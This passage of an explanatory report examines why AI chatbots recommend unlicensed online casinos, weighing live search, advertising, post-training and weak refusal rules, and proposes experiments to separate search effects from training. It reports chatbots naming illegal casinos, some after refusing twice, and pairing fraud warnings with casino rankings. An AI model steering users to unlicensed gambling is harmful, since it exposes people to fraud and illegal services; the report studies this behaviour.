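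Live search is the strongest rival explanation. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot uses information from websites, and two of the tools in the Dutch study, Perplexity and Google's AI mode, are built around search. Dimas's account supports this explanation too, since pages written to rank in search results will reach a chatbot that searches. Search can also lead people to unlicensed casinos without a chatbot. The KVA warned in September that Google's autocomplete and ordinary results may lead Dutch users to illegal casinos, according to SoloAzar's *KVA Warns Google Search Suggestions May Direct Dutch Users to Illegal Online* (2026).

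In one reply from early 2026, Gemini described casinos without verification to a user in Poland as "a popular trend in 2026". A model can't have learned about 2026 trends from text written before then, so the claim may have come from search. But Gemini may equally have had the current date and filled in the year, as affiliates do when they update a headline.

Search could produce an answer like Copilot's in France even if pretraining had not taught the model to condemn a harm while promoting it. If Copilot retrieved a page that warned about fraud and then ranked ten casinos, a faithful summary would include both the warning and the ranking.

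Paid placement is easier to rule out, at least for ChatGPT. OpenAI brought advertising in ChatGPT to the Netherlands in late August 2026 but did not allow gambling advertisements, according to Noeken (2026), in *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT nevertheless named unlicensed casinos in every series of the Dutch study, so OpenAI was evidently stricter about gambling in advertisements than in the chatbot's unpaid recommendations.

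Post-training probably explains much of the chatbots' willingness to make these recommendations. Developers train chatbots to answer questions, and "which casinos are best" looks like an ordinary consumer question. The variation between products also supports this explanation. Companies don't fully disclose their training corpora, but large collections of web text tend to include many of the same pages. If those pages were the main cause, Claude and Grok would probably have behaved more alike in the European test. This evidence is not conclusive, because different filters or search tools could account for some of the difference.

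Leading prompts inflate the totals but can't fully explain them, given the Greek casino and Podqi shopper cases. The Texas prompt was partly leading. It named no platform, but the user said they intended to bet and asked where, so a chatbot could only help by naming a place.

Weak refusal rules also matter. Five of the Dutch tools refused twice before complying, so their developers had covered the subject, but not well enough. In other cases, a rule against helping with crimes may not have applied because only the casino was breaking the law, or because the chatbot treated the bet as legal.

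Search and post-training together could explain nearly everything the testers recorded. Dimas may still be right that promotional pages in the training data contributed, perhaps by supplying names and stock phrases, but none of these tests could have detected such an effect.

### Separating search from training

When a chatbot recommends a harmful service, the service's name and the chatbot's willingness to give it may come from different sources. The chatbot might find a casino's name through search but be willing to give it because of post-training, or it might have learned the name in pretraining and give it only because its refusal rule failed. A tester who records only whether an unlicensed casino's name appeared can't distinguish these cases.

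Researchers could get further by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how they might read some of the possible results.

| Observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With search switched off, the chatbot names the same sites | It learned the names in training |
| With search switched off, it agrees to help but names few real sites | It got the names from search, and its willingness from training |
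| It names a site that opened after its training data ended | It got that name from search |
| Before post-training, the model tends to follow a condemnation with a ranking; afterwards it doesn't | Pretraining taught the sequence, and post-training suppressed it |
| It does so only after post-training | Post-training taught the sequence |

Switching off search is the easiest of these tests, and the Princeton prompts would suit it well. Each prompt needs several runs, since answers vary. A chatbot trained to rely on search may decline or invent names when it can't look anything up, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model would refuse if it had the names.

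Controlling what the search returns would also help. A researcher could do this without pretraining a model, by giving the chatbot two versions of the same ranking of casinos, one with an opening paragraph about fraud and one without. If the chatbot warned users in both cases, its warnings would come from training, but if it warned them only after reading the paragraph about fraud, they would come from the page. The researcher could also check whether the paragraph made the chatbot more or less likely to pass on the casinos' names.

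Comparing a model before and after post-training is harder. A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Researchers would therefore give it the opening of an article that condemns unlicensed casinos and measure the probability it assigns to a ranked list of them as the next passage. They would repeat this with openings that mention the casinos without judging them, then run both tests on the finished assistant. This requires a developer that releases both versions, so it would have to be done mostly with open models, and the results might not apply to ChatGPT or Copilot.

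If a model was trained on a public dataset such as Dolma 3, researchers could also search that dataset for names and phrases from the model's answers. A phrase like "secure and fast" is useless because it could come from a review of almost anything. An obscure casino's name is much better, and if it appears in only forty documents, someone can read them all. A match shows only that the model could have learned the name there. Statistical methods can estimate how much a given document influenced an answer, but they are approximate and require a lot of computation for large models.

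A model's willingness to recommend a harmful service would be harder to trace to training data than the service's name, since the willingness need not come from any particular set of documents. The most informative evidence would be a detail that the model repeats along with the name. Suppose an obscure casino appears in the training text mainly on pages that warn about its slow withdrawals and then rank it first. If the model, with search off, gives the same warning and the same ranking, it very likely learned both from those pages.
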